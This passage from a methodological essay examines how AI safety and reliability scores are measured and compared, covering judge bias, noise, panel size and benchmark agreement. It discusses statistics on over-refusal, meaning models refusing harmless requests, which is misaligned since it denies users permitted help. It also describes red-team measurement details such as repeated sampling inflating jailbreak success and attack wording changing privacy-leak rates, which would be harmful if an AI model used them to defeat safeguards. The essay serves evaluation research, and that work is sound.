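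In the invented example, suppose the method parts of the two templates' scores correlate at 0.6 because the judge is biased toward the same chatbots each time. This adds 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 to every correlation between the templates. The same-property correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.61, and the correlation between scores with different properties and different templates rises from 0.12 to 0.33. Correlations within a template stay at 0.47. Because 0.61 exceeds 0.47, the matrix now passes the rule it failed before, though the scores are no better. The ratio estimate also rises, from 0.30 to 0.33 / 0.61 = 0.54.

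The only figure that stays the same in both versions is the 0.28 gap between the same-property correlation and the correlation between scores that share neither property nor method. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend looking at how much higher the same-property correlations are than the neighboring correlations, not just at how high they are.

In one study of 125 participants, observers watched a group discussion and rated everyone's popularity and expansiveness (liking lots of other people) in the same task. The two ratings correlated at 0.84. When the same observers watched the participants play roles, the correlation was 0.73. But when the researcher worked out popularity from whom the participants named as friends, and expansiveness from their guesses about one another's choices, it was 0.47. An AI judge that reads a transcript once and scores it for both safety and reliability is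 in much the same position as those observers, although the size of the effect may not carry over from people to language models.

Judges can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. Campbell and Fiske analyzed ratings of 124 trainee psychologists made by the trainees, their teammates and staff. Staff and teammates agreed most, with a correlation of 0.71 for assertiveness, compared with 0.46 between teammates and trainees. One reason may have been that the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, but both groups were also judging from the outside, and both scores drew on three people. A second AI judge that receives the first one's verdict also loses its independence, and two judges that share an underlying model may lack it too.

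A different method of probing should use prompts from another source, another form of exchange and another kind of judge. If the evaluator can change only one of these, the comparison is still useful, but it tests only that one. For example, regrading old transcripts with a new judge can reveal the old judge's bias but nothing about the prompts.

Campbell and Fiske also suggest including traits that ought to be unrelated. None of the four properties is an obvious candidate, since a careful developer may improve them all, but an evaluator could add a trivial trait, such as how often a chatbot uses British spelling. If the judge's marks for spelling rose and fell with its marks for safety, but a simple count of British spellings did not, the judge would probably be the cause.

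### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio and its cut-offs

Few researchers have several methods, so many use a statistic that needs only one. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which entered marketing research in 2015, starts from the individual items of a test. In a probe set, these would be the single probes. For two properties, it is

average correlation between items for different properties / √(average among items for A × average among items for B)

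The result resembles the 0.12 / 0.40 above, but the items usually come from one questionnaire, or here from one probe set with one judge, so the method variance enters both the numerator and the denominator. In the invented example the ratio would be (0.12 + 0.35) / (0.40 + 0.35) = 0.63, the same value the correction for noise gave. The values match because the ratio is itself a correlation corrected for noise with a very old consistency formula, as Rönkkö and Cho (2022) prove in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*. They also object that the ratio's name falsely suggests a link to the 1959 matrix.

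Researchers usually accept two properties as distinct if the ratio is below 0.85 or 0.90. With only one method per property, this test can reject distinct properties or accept a single property as two. Suppose that safety and reliability are unrelated, but that the method they share supplies 0.65 of each score's variance and the property only 0.10. The ratio is 0.65 / 0.75 = 0.87, so the pair fails at the 0.85 cutoff. Now suppose that a vendor uses a rule to score one set of safety answers, has librarians grade another, and labels the librarians' score "security". With the original variances, the two scores correlate at 0.40 and the ratio is 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53, so the pair easily passes at either cutoff even though both scores measure safety.

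Rönkkö and Cho also object that the formula assumes all items are equally good. In their simulations with 250 cases and three items of very uneven quality for each trait, a true correlation of 0.90 came out at 0.99 on average, and a perfect correlation at 1.10. They argue that no simulation can find the right cut-off, because the answer depends on how the researcher sets it up.

Rönkkö and Cho's main point is that a correlation alone can't establish whether two things are distinct. Biological sex and gender identity may correlate above 0.99, but they are different things with different causes. Two measures of the same thing can also correlate weakly. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Each shows zero when the temperature is out of its range, so their readings correlate at only about 0.45, even though both measure temperature.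 Two safety tests could behave like this if one were so easy that it could tell apart only the worst chatbots and the other so hard that it could tell apart only the best.

Rönkkö and Cho propose grades instead of a single cut-off. The researcher estimates the correlation between the two properties, preferably with a factor model, and looks at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. Below 0.8 there is no evidence of a problem. From 0.8 to 0.9 the problem is marginal, from 0.9 to 1 it is moderate, and at 1 or above the scores are indistinguishable. Grades are more sensible than a pass mark, and using them requires the tester to report the uncertainty. But with only one method, the grades still can't separate the effects of the properties from those of the method, which Rönkkö and Cho accept when they limit their advice to single-method studies.

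### Weaknesses of the 1959 rules

The rules don't measure how badly a matrix fails. If 130 of the 144 comparisons in the library matrix came out right, evaluators might disagree about whether that was good. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe a common remedy that uses the averages of the three kinds of correlation. In one study, five raters scored people's work on four aspects of performance. The average correlation was 0.29 for ratings with nothing in common, 0.52 for ratings by the same rater and 0.42 for ratings of the same aspect. Subtracting 0.29 from each of the others gives 0.23 for the rater and 0.13 for the aspect, so the rater mattered more than the aspect. The same subtraction in the invented example gives 0.35 for the method and 0.28 for the property. However, averages can't show which of the 12 scores is the bad one.

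Noise also distorts the comparisons. Suppose the librarians have time to grade only a few sessions, and the extra error doubles the variance of their scores. The correlation between rule-checked and librarian-graded safety falls from 0.40 to 0.40 / √2 = 0.28. Correlations among the rule-checked scores stay at 0.47, so the rule-based method now seems far more dominant, though it hasn't changed. Campbell and Fiske knew this and told readers to take consistency into account, but their rules use the raw correlations.

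The rules also make unstated assumptions. According to Schmitt and Stults, critics soon noticed that the rules treat methods as uncorrelated with each other and with the traits, and treat each method as affecting all traits equally. AI judges could easily violate the last assumption. A judge that favors long refusals will distort safety scores a good deal but will barely affect scores for answers about opening hours.

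It isn't always clear what counts as a method, either. Marsh and colleagues analyzed data on 18,047 schoolchildren, with five traits such as self-confidence and achievement measured in each of five school subjects. They corrected the correlations for noise and tested each rule statistically, which the 1959 version doesn't do. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average, and different traits in the same subject at 0.39. If the subjects are the methods, the traits narrowly pass the third rule. If the subjects are what the researcher wants to measure, they fail it, because 0.39 would have to be the higher figure. The same question arises with probes, because one tester will treat a chatbot's general readiness to refuse as a nuisance that contaminates every score, while another will treat it as safety.

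Psychologists cite the matrix far more often than they fill one in. Rönkkö and Cho found 105 articles in three management journals from 2013 to 2016 that looked for evidence of discriminant validity, and only one used the matrix. Trochim says it is rarely used because every trait must be measured by every method and because interpreting the results takes judgment, which he compares to a doctor reading an x-ray. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that AI benchmarks seldom fit the design because their builders don't vary methods systematically.

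An evaluator who fills in the matrix may find that the same-property correlations are near zero, which Campbell and Fiske considered common. They list three explanations: neither method measures the property, only one does, or the property isn't a single thing and each method measures a different part of it. If rule-checked and librarian-graded safety were unrelated, the evaluator could have the librarians grade the scripted answers. If their grades agreed with the rule, the more likely explanation would be that the prompts differ or that safety isn't one property, rather than that the judges differ.

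## Choosing the systems and getting scores stable enough to correlate

Near-zero correlations can also have more mundane causes than the three that Campbell and Fiske list. The scores may be mostly noise, or the panel may contain too few systems or systems that hardly differ. But first, the scores have to be comparable across systems.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a lower attack success rate, such as 15% for one chatbot and 30% for another, often isn't enough to conclude that the first chatbot is safer. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately ("measurement validity"). A medical trial that compared two-year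 survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

Unequal numbers of attempts cause the same problem in red-teaming. In a study discussed by Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their own attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B and 0.31 for a rival attack. Their attack collected 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival attack collected only one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova's team also sent plain requests, with no attack technique, to the smaller Llama 2 7B. They tried each request 50 times at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 attack methods had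 reached 88%, with about as many tries but a different judge.

Giving every chatbot the same number of attempts per probe makes the comparison fair, but the choice of number can still change which chatbot looks safer. Suppose one chatbot always gives in to 20% of the probes and never to the rest, while another has a 5% chance of giving in on each attempt at any probe. With one attempt per probe, the expected attack success rates are 20% and 5%. With 50 attempts, they are 20% and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The number of attempts is therefore part of the method, and two correct safety scores based on different numbers of attempts can rank the same chatbots in opposite orders.

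The prompts can also fail to represent what the tester wants to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time, and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A chatbot that answered all ten would look unsafe mainly because it answered requests that didn't clearly break the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues also object to comparing success rates between risk categories, because one category may have beginner-level prompts and another graduate-level ones. That matters less for correlations, which don't depend on average scores.

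Judges are harder to equalize. If α is the true share of answers that are failures, h the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, the expected attack success rate is

hα + f(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the expected reported rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply the judge catches 90% of one system's failures (h) and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable answers (f), against 76% and 16% for the other. If h and f were the same for every system, the reported rates would be a straight-line function of the true ones, and the judge's errors would affect the correlations only by adding noise. An evaluator should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately for each system, as Chouldechova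 and colleagues recommend. In one published case, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule, but 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge.

Even with one judge, the result depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared two open models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma failed about 11 times as often as GPT-OSS when harmful answers and failures to refuse counted as failures, but 2.5 times as often when gibberish counted too. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6% of its answers. Gibberish is a reliability failure under this report's definitions, so it shouldn't also count under safety.

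### Noise that passes for distinctness

Noise in the scores can make two properties look more separate than they are. Suppose safety and reliability scores correlate at 0.45 across a panel, and the scores have consistencies of 0.60 and 0.70. Even if the two properties were identical, noise would limit the correlation to √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.65. The standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by that limit, which gives an estimated correlation between the properties of 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69.

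To find a score's consistency, the evaluator can split the probes at random into two halves, score every system on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores across the panel. This gives the consistency of a test half as long. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to full length:

full-length consistency = 2r / (1 + r)

If the two halves of the safety set correlate at 0.43, the whole set has a consistency of 0.60 by the Spearman-Brown formula. All variations of one probe should go into the same half, since otherwise the halves will agree partly because they contain nearly the same prompts. A more general version of the formula predicts the consistency of a longer test. Tripling the number of similar probes would raise it from 0.60 to (3 × 0.60) / (1 + 2 × 0.60) = 0.82.

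The evaluator can also send the same probes again and correlate the two runs. This correlation reflects randomness in the answers and the grading, but not in the choice of probes, so split-half consistency is the better measure if the score is meant to represent more than those particular probes. Neither measure guarantees that the results will hold for other systems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports split-half consistencies of at least 0.927 and correlations between runs of at least 0.965 for its questionnaire, but notes that stable scores for the same 25 models don't show that new models would produce the same factors.

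Reruns can also make scores look more stable than they are. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), AI judges graded the same answers repeatedly. At first, 99.8% of the repeat grades were identical because the service was returning stored copies. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges almost never contradicted themselves.

Some of the real variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. The judge's label (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) changed at least once for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, and 19.4% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of five runs on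 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Testing at temperature 0 would give steadier scores, but not for the system in use if the library runs its chatbot at temperature 1.

Part of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen looked at prompts where a model had given exactly the same answer five times. The judge labeled those identical answers inconsistently for 9 of 154 prompts with Qwen 2.5, but only 1 of 643 with Llama. The same judge can therefore add different amounts of noise to different systems' scores.

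Many such errors cancel out in an average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged judge on the same answers altered the outcome for 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about a point. A point matters more when the systems are close together, because consistency is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, consistency is 100 / 101 = 0.99 when the true scores have a standard deviation of ten points, and 0.50 when theirs is also one point.

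More answers per prompt help up to a point. Broadwater collected up to 100 answers to each of about 90 safety prompts and found that the estimated failure rates settled after 20 to 50. Models that looked similar after three answers each sometimes looked quite different after 100, though part of that change may be due to a difference in scoring rules between the two tests. Repetition can't fix a judge's favoritism toward certain systems. Anand treats it as error and shows that with one judge, however many prompts the evaluator adds, consistency can't rise above

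system variance / (system variance + variance from the judge's favoritism)

The correction for noise is unreliable when the consistencies are low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of how hard images are for an image classifier, separately for 100 classes of image. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible, because some estimated consistencies were close to zero. They propose correcting only when both consistencies are significantly above zero, dividing by the upper end of the plausible range for each, and otherwise reporting the raw correlation. In simulations with a true consistency of 0.2, this more than halved the squared error with 500 units, but with 20 units the correction was not applied in 94% of runs. A panel of chatbots is usually closer to 20 than to 500, so an evaluator with noisy scores should collect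 more answers before applying the correction.

Noise can raise a correlation too. If the judge takes the safety and reliability scores from the same run, one unlucky answer may lower both. In a simulation by Li and Ni, errors that correlated at 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimated correlation. Taking each score from a separate run avoids this.

### How many systems, and which ones

Precise scores for a few systems still give an imprecise correlation. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to

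z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n independent systems. We go 1.96 standard errors in each direction and convert the ends back. For an observed correlation of 0.40, this gives the following intervals.

| Independent systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 | −0.08 to 0.73 |
| 53 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| 134 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

With 18 systems, the interval around a correlation of 0.45 is −0.02 to 0.76, so the properties could be unrelated or closely related. Correcting for noise by dividing by 0.65 widens this to about −0.03 to 1.17. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models when checking whether benchmarks agree, and calculates that its own 15 are enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. The matrix needs finer distinctions. In the invented library example,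 the result depended on whether 0.40 was lower than 0.47, and even the interval for 134 systems contains both.

These figures assume that the systems are independent, but models from one family usually aren't, because they share training data and methods. A sample of 18 library chatbots may run on only three underlying models. Anand's 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each.

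Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families, so they resampled by family. A computer draws families at random, with replacement, until it has as many families as the original panel, and includes every model from each family it draws. It calculates the correlation, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the members of each family were identical, the 53 models would provide only as much information as 31, and the interval around a correlation of 0.40 would be 0.05 to 0.66 instead of 0.15 to 0.60. Resampling can't produce a reliable interval for a panel of three families, because there is too little variety to draw from.

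The systems also have to differ on what the probes measure. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues. This test is saturated, meaning it is so easy for most of the models that their scores bunch at the top. On HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, only 19 of the 77 scored above 0.95.

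Spagliardi's team used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each prompt is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. This spread the top models out again, but harder probes are a better remedy because the method can't add information missing from the original responses. Scores of 0.990 and 0.995 on 1,000 prompts differ by five answers, which could easily be chance. The new rankings also correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or higher, so a rank correlation with another score would barely change.

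Before computing correlations, Desai and colleagues screened for saturation by dropping four of 56 benchmarks, on which the gap between the best and median models was less than 5% of the scale. They dropped four more whose model rankings disagreed with those in HELM, an existing collection of benchmark results. The rankings apparently disagreed because the scoring gave models credit for using the right answer format. This second check was crude because only three models were in both data sets, and a rank correlation among three models without ties can take only four values.

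A panel can have a restricted range even when the test isn't saturated. Suppose safety and reliability correlate at 0.60 across all chatbots, and an evaluator keeps only chatbots with similar safety scores, so that the standard deviation of safety falls by half. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation falls to

(0.60 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.60² + 0.60² × 0.5²) = 0.35

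When Anand narrowed the panel to ten frontier models, differences between systems made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets. The properties are as closely related as before, but such small differences are a practical problem for anyone who tests only the leading models.

The panel can also be too varied. A few very old models that fail at everything will raise most correlations, but that tells a buyer little about how to choose between two current products. The panel should probably resemble the buyer's market, even if this means a weaker correlation and a wider interval.

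### Across systems or within one system

All of these correlations compare systems, so they show whether chatbots that are safer than others are also more reliable. A researcher can also correlate two grades across the answers or conversations of a single system. That answers a different question, such as whether the conversations in which a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours are also the ones in which it leaks the door code.

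The correlation between steadiness and refusal across models can have the opposite sign to the correlation within a model. Across the four models that Larsen tested, the one with the steadiest answers, Gemma 3 12B, refused harmful requests least often (78.5%), while the one that refused most often (92.5%) tied for the least steady. Within each model, however, the prompts it complied with more often got less steady answers, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70. Four models are far too few to establish the pattern across systems, even with hundreds of prompts per model.

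Someone auditing a single library's chatbot may need both kinds of correlation. The correlation across systems helps the auditor decide whether to report this probe set's safety and reliability scores separately. It has to come from a panel of systems, and it applies to the library's chatbot only if the chatbot resembles them. The correlation within the chatbot helps the library fix it. For example, if leaks and wrong answers are both more common late in long conversations, limiting the length may reduce both. To measure this correlation, the auditor needs safety and reliability grades for the same conversations, preferably from different judges so that one judge's mistake doesn't affect both grades.

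The auditor can't use one product's pattern of failures to predict another's. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much eight models' results changed when irrelevant text was added to a question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, each model's pattern of affected questions was fairly repeatable, with a consistency of at least 0.75, but the patterns were almost uncorrelated between models.

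## Testing whether benchmarks agree by concept or by format

Filling in the library matrix would mean building twelve tests. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues instead collected 56 benchmarks that other people had already built. They ran these on the same 53 models and checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models in the same order.

The benchmarks cover four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias). No group is labeled reliability, transparency or impact. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful, is a reliability failure under the definitions above, so the study offers a little evidence on whether safety can be measured separately from reliability, but it mostly tests whether safety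 is a single concept.

### Labels, rankings and hidden traits

Benchmark papers describe their aims differently, so Desai's team had to decide how to group the benchmarks, and another team might have grouped them differently. They took a short phrase from each paper, used the HELM collection's categories where available, and sorted the rest by similarity. For example, they put both Aegis, a "content safety dataset", and the part of SG-Bench meant to measure "safety discrimination capabilities" under safety detection.

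Screening for saturation and scoring problems left 48 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation, which uses the models' ranks instead of their scores. They averaged these correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels, and resampled model families to get the intervals.

A second analysis used the answers to individual items, on the 37 benchmarks where each answer is simply right or wrong. It assumes that model m passes item i with probability

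P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

where θ is a hidden trait of the model and b is the difficulty of the item. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, first with one θ per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate θ for each. They used 80% of the answers for fitting and predicted the other 20%. Their measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail. The gain from using separate traits is

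ΔAUC = AUC with separate traits − AUC with a shared trait

If the gain is near zero, one trait describes both benchmarks about equally well. A larger gain suggests that the two benchmarks separate the models differently.

### A matrix with empty cells

Existing benchmarks rarely fit Campbell and Fiske's design because their builders mostly choose the format that suits the subject. The reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in the study are graded as follows.

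| Concept | By a language-model judge | By another method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 8 |
| Comprehension | 0 | 2 |

Two cells are empty and one contains a single benchmark. If the nine judge-graded refusal benchmarks agree with each other and disagree with the reasoning benchmarks, the cause could be the concept or the judge. Desai and colleagues therefore ran only part of the 1959 comparison on the full collection, and looked for method effects in two smaller groups where they had some chance of detecting them.

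### Agreement within and between concepts

Two benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked the models in a similar order, but two benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety concepts. Many pairs within refusal, safety detection and bias had correlations near or below zero. The item analysis is consistent with this, since separate traits improved the AUC by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label and by 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label.

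The capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. With summarization excluded, two benchmarks for different capabilities correlated as strongly as two for the same capability. The gain from separate traits was 0.016 between two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, so the capability labels are almost useless for predicting which benchmarks correlate.

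Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior also correlated more strongly with the capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference in the size of the correlations was only 0.04. Some of the correlations are also negative. The unsafe-behavior group includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which models that know more score as less safe.

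### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks do rank models differently. When all scores were arranged so that higher is better, the two correlated at −0.42 on average, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Using separate traits improved the AUC by 0.062 for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, more than for any other combination of concepts. The gain was 0.021 for pairs within refusal and 0.010 for pairs within over-refusal.

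However, the 0.062 doesn't show that two different tendencies are involved. If models differed only in how readily they refuse, a cautious model would do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. The shared-trait formula would then fail, because it assumes that more of the trait improves both scores. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behavior scores for this reason before comparing them with capability scores, but they don't mention doing the same for over-refusal.

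The correlation is better evidence, since −0.42 is far from −1, but it also depends on the tests. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful and harmless prompts and sent them to 24 models. The models' refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts correlated at 0.84, which looks much more like a single tendency.

If the reliability score counts refusals of harmless questions as failures, it will probably correlate negatively with the safety score. Either way, a tester should report the two scores separately, because averaging them would hide the difference between a chatbot that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing.

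### Shared design against shared concept

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race, so they can be used to build a small version of the proper matrix, with gender and race as the properties and the benchmarks as the methods. BBQ, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. If BBQ's gender score measures gender bias, it should agree more closely with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's race score.

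Instead, scores for different targets on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same target on different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation for the same target across benchmarks was at most 0.28. A general tendency toward prejudice can't explain the gap, because it would also raise the correlations between benchmarks. The benchmark's design evidently matters more here than the target group.

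For the second comparison, Desai and colleagues used the 20 benchmarks in the table above, which form 190 pairs. They used a regression called a partial Mantel test to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a format. A larger coefficient means that sharing that feature is more strongly linked to the correlation.

| How they coded format | Coefficient for format | Coefficient for concept |
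|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge or no judge | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, the coefficients for concept and format are both statistically significant, and the one for format is twice as large. With the simpler coding, the effect of concept disappears and only format predicts similarity. Desai and colleagues conclude that whether two benchmarks both use a language-model judge predicts their similarity better than whether they measure the same concept.

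The empty cells make this conclusion shaky. With the simpler coding, 155 of the 190 pairs share both concept and format or share neither, so they can't separate the two. Of the other 35, 19 involve one benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, which is the only refusal test graded without a judge. The remaining 16 each match a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. These count as evidence for format, but the two benchmarks would probably correlate anyway, because more capable models do better at both.

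The evidence on SG-Bench is also mixed. In the rankings, it groups with other multiple-choice tests and correlates at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. But giving each benchmark in those two pairs its own trait improved the AUC by 0.035 and 0.030, roughly twice the typical gain for a safety benchmark paired with a capability benchmark. The item answers therefore suggest that SG-Bench measures something besides reasoning.

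The quirks of one judge are also unlikely to have produced the whole effect. The nine judge-graded refusal benchmarks use five different judges between them. Replacing the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama 3.3 70B on the benchmarks where both had graded the answers left the difference between the two coefficients at 0.58. The judges may share biases, or free-text answers may matter more than who grades them. The nine benchmarks may also agree simply because they all measure refusal.

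The p-values also need some caution. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) cites earlier reports of false positives and low power in Mantel tests, including problems with the partial version when nearby places have similar data. Benchmarks can be related in a similar way, as with the English and non-English halves of XSafety. Of the two results, the one for bias, where each benchmark scores both targets, is more convincing.

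### The relabeling test

A matrix can also reveal that a single benchmark has the wrong label. For a benchmark under suspicion, Desai and colleagues calculate

average |ρ| with benchmarks for the proposed concept − average |ρ| with other benchmarks for its current concept

where |ρ| is the size of the rank correlation, ignoring its sign. A positive result favors the new label.

They tried this on BBQ-accuracy, the share of BBQ questions that a model answers correctly. Its current label is bias, and the proposed label was reasoning, based on an earlier factor analysis. The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This may be because the accuracy score doesn't distinguish bias from careless reading. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong, although the passage doesn't include that information. A biased model may answer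 "John", but so may a model that reads carelessly.

This matters because developers cite BBQ-accuracy when they announce models. Of the bias benchmarks the study collected, it was the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If better reasoning raises the score, a developer can report progress on bias without having done anything to reduce it.

DecodingTrust-Fair, also labeled bias, was 0.14 closer to knowledge. The model predicts from a description of a person whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the score is based on the difference in predictions between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show a larger difference and get a worse score. For this benchmark, the researchers chose the proposed label after seeing a strong correlation with knowledge in the same data, so the p-value of 0.002 is probably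 too low.

By contrast, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench stayed firmly under its current label, with results from −0.62 to −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so the test doesn't favor capability for every safety benchmark. But OR-Bench shares its format and judge with the other two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and SGXSTest, and not with the capability benchmarks. The test would therefore have favored the current label even if the three agreed only because of their format.

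A tester who suspects that a safety score really measures how well chatbots follow instructions could run the same calculation, as long as both groups of comparison tests include a mix of formats. Otherwise, the calculation may just sort the scores by format.

### Three explanations for weak agreement

When two benchmarks with the same label rank models differently, the disagreement may be only noise, so it doesn't necessarily mean that either benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues correlated the rankings without correcting for noise. A repeat run would show how much of the disagreement is due to it.

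The label may also be too broad. The bias group contains DecodingTrust-Fair, which rewards equal predictions for different groups, and a test of "difference awareness", which rewards treating groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that ignores group membership could do well on the first and badly on the second, even if both tests work perfectly.

Deniz and colleagues found a similar mixture in an existing safety score, an average of nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two run its output through a filter for harmful language. The average of the seven ranked the 24 models much as the newly generated harmful prompts did, with a correlation of 0.85. Adding the other two reduced the correlation to −0.04. Two tests can outweigh seven if their scores vary much more between models, which is probably what happened. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family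 refused 98% to 99% of the new harmful prompts but scored only about 42% on one of the filters. On a panel of ten models, none from Qwen, the nine-test average had a correlation of 0.64 with results on the new prompts. The near-zero correlation may therefore be largely due to the Qwen 3.5 models.

The third explanation is that the concept is an index, whose parts needn't agree. Desai and colleagues accept this, citing the Apgar score as an example, and don't treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction. Labels like "bias" or "refusal" are too coarse to show which part each benchmark covers.

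A single benchmark can also measure several abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analyzed 81 models' answers to HarmBench, which Desai's team counted under refusal. They estimated each model's ability to resist direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two abilities correlated at 0.79, but resistance to copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Whether a model recites a protected text probably depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training. About a quarter of HarmBench's items are copyright requests, so it could disagree with a refusal benchmark that has none even if neither is flawed. The weaker correlations also undermine the assumption in Desai's item analysis that each benchmark measures one trait, which Desai's team says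 is unlikely to hold everywhere.

Desai and colleagues' other main reservation is that general ability may account for much of the 0.29 gap between capability and safety. The open models in the panel range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones at almost everything, which raises the correlations among capability benchmarks whatever their labels. The study didn't control for this, and they suggest that future work subtract the first principal component, the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in scores.

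They checked whether old models were responsible for the results by splitting the panel at October 2024. The gap was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones. Eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, for OR-Bench, still favored the benchmark's current label, but the intervals had become too wide to exclude zero.

### From fixed prompts to adaptive probes

To keep costs down, Desai's team left out every task that takes more than one turn. A red-team tool, however, may hold a conversation and choose each message based on the last answer. Some of the benchmark findings should still apply to such tools, because vague labels and shared formats can mislead in the same way and an evaluator can apply the same calculations to attack success rates.

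Some evidence also suggests that rankings stay similar when the prompts change. The 0.85 correlation that Deniz and colleagues found was between old, public refusal tests and prompts that no model had seen before. But every model received the same new prompts, one at a time, so the test did not adapt to the model being tested.

Their privacy tests show how much an attack's wording can matter. They hid the same kinds of invented personal data in documents and tried to extract it in six ways. When asked to paraphrase the document, GPT-5 leaked data in 93% of attempts and Claude 4.5 in 56%. When the request looked like a database query, GPT-5 leaked nothing and Claude 4.5 leaked data in 8% of attempts. Which model leaks more therefore depends on which of these two attacks a tester uses.

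Longer conversations may change the rankings too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on single messages and on conversations with four user messages fixed in advance. InternLM2.5-20B ranked first on the single messages, but GLM-4-32B ranked first on the conversations. The two sets contain different scenarios, so length may not be the only reason the top model changed.

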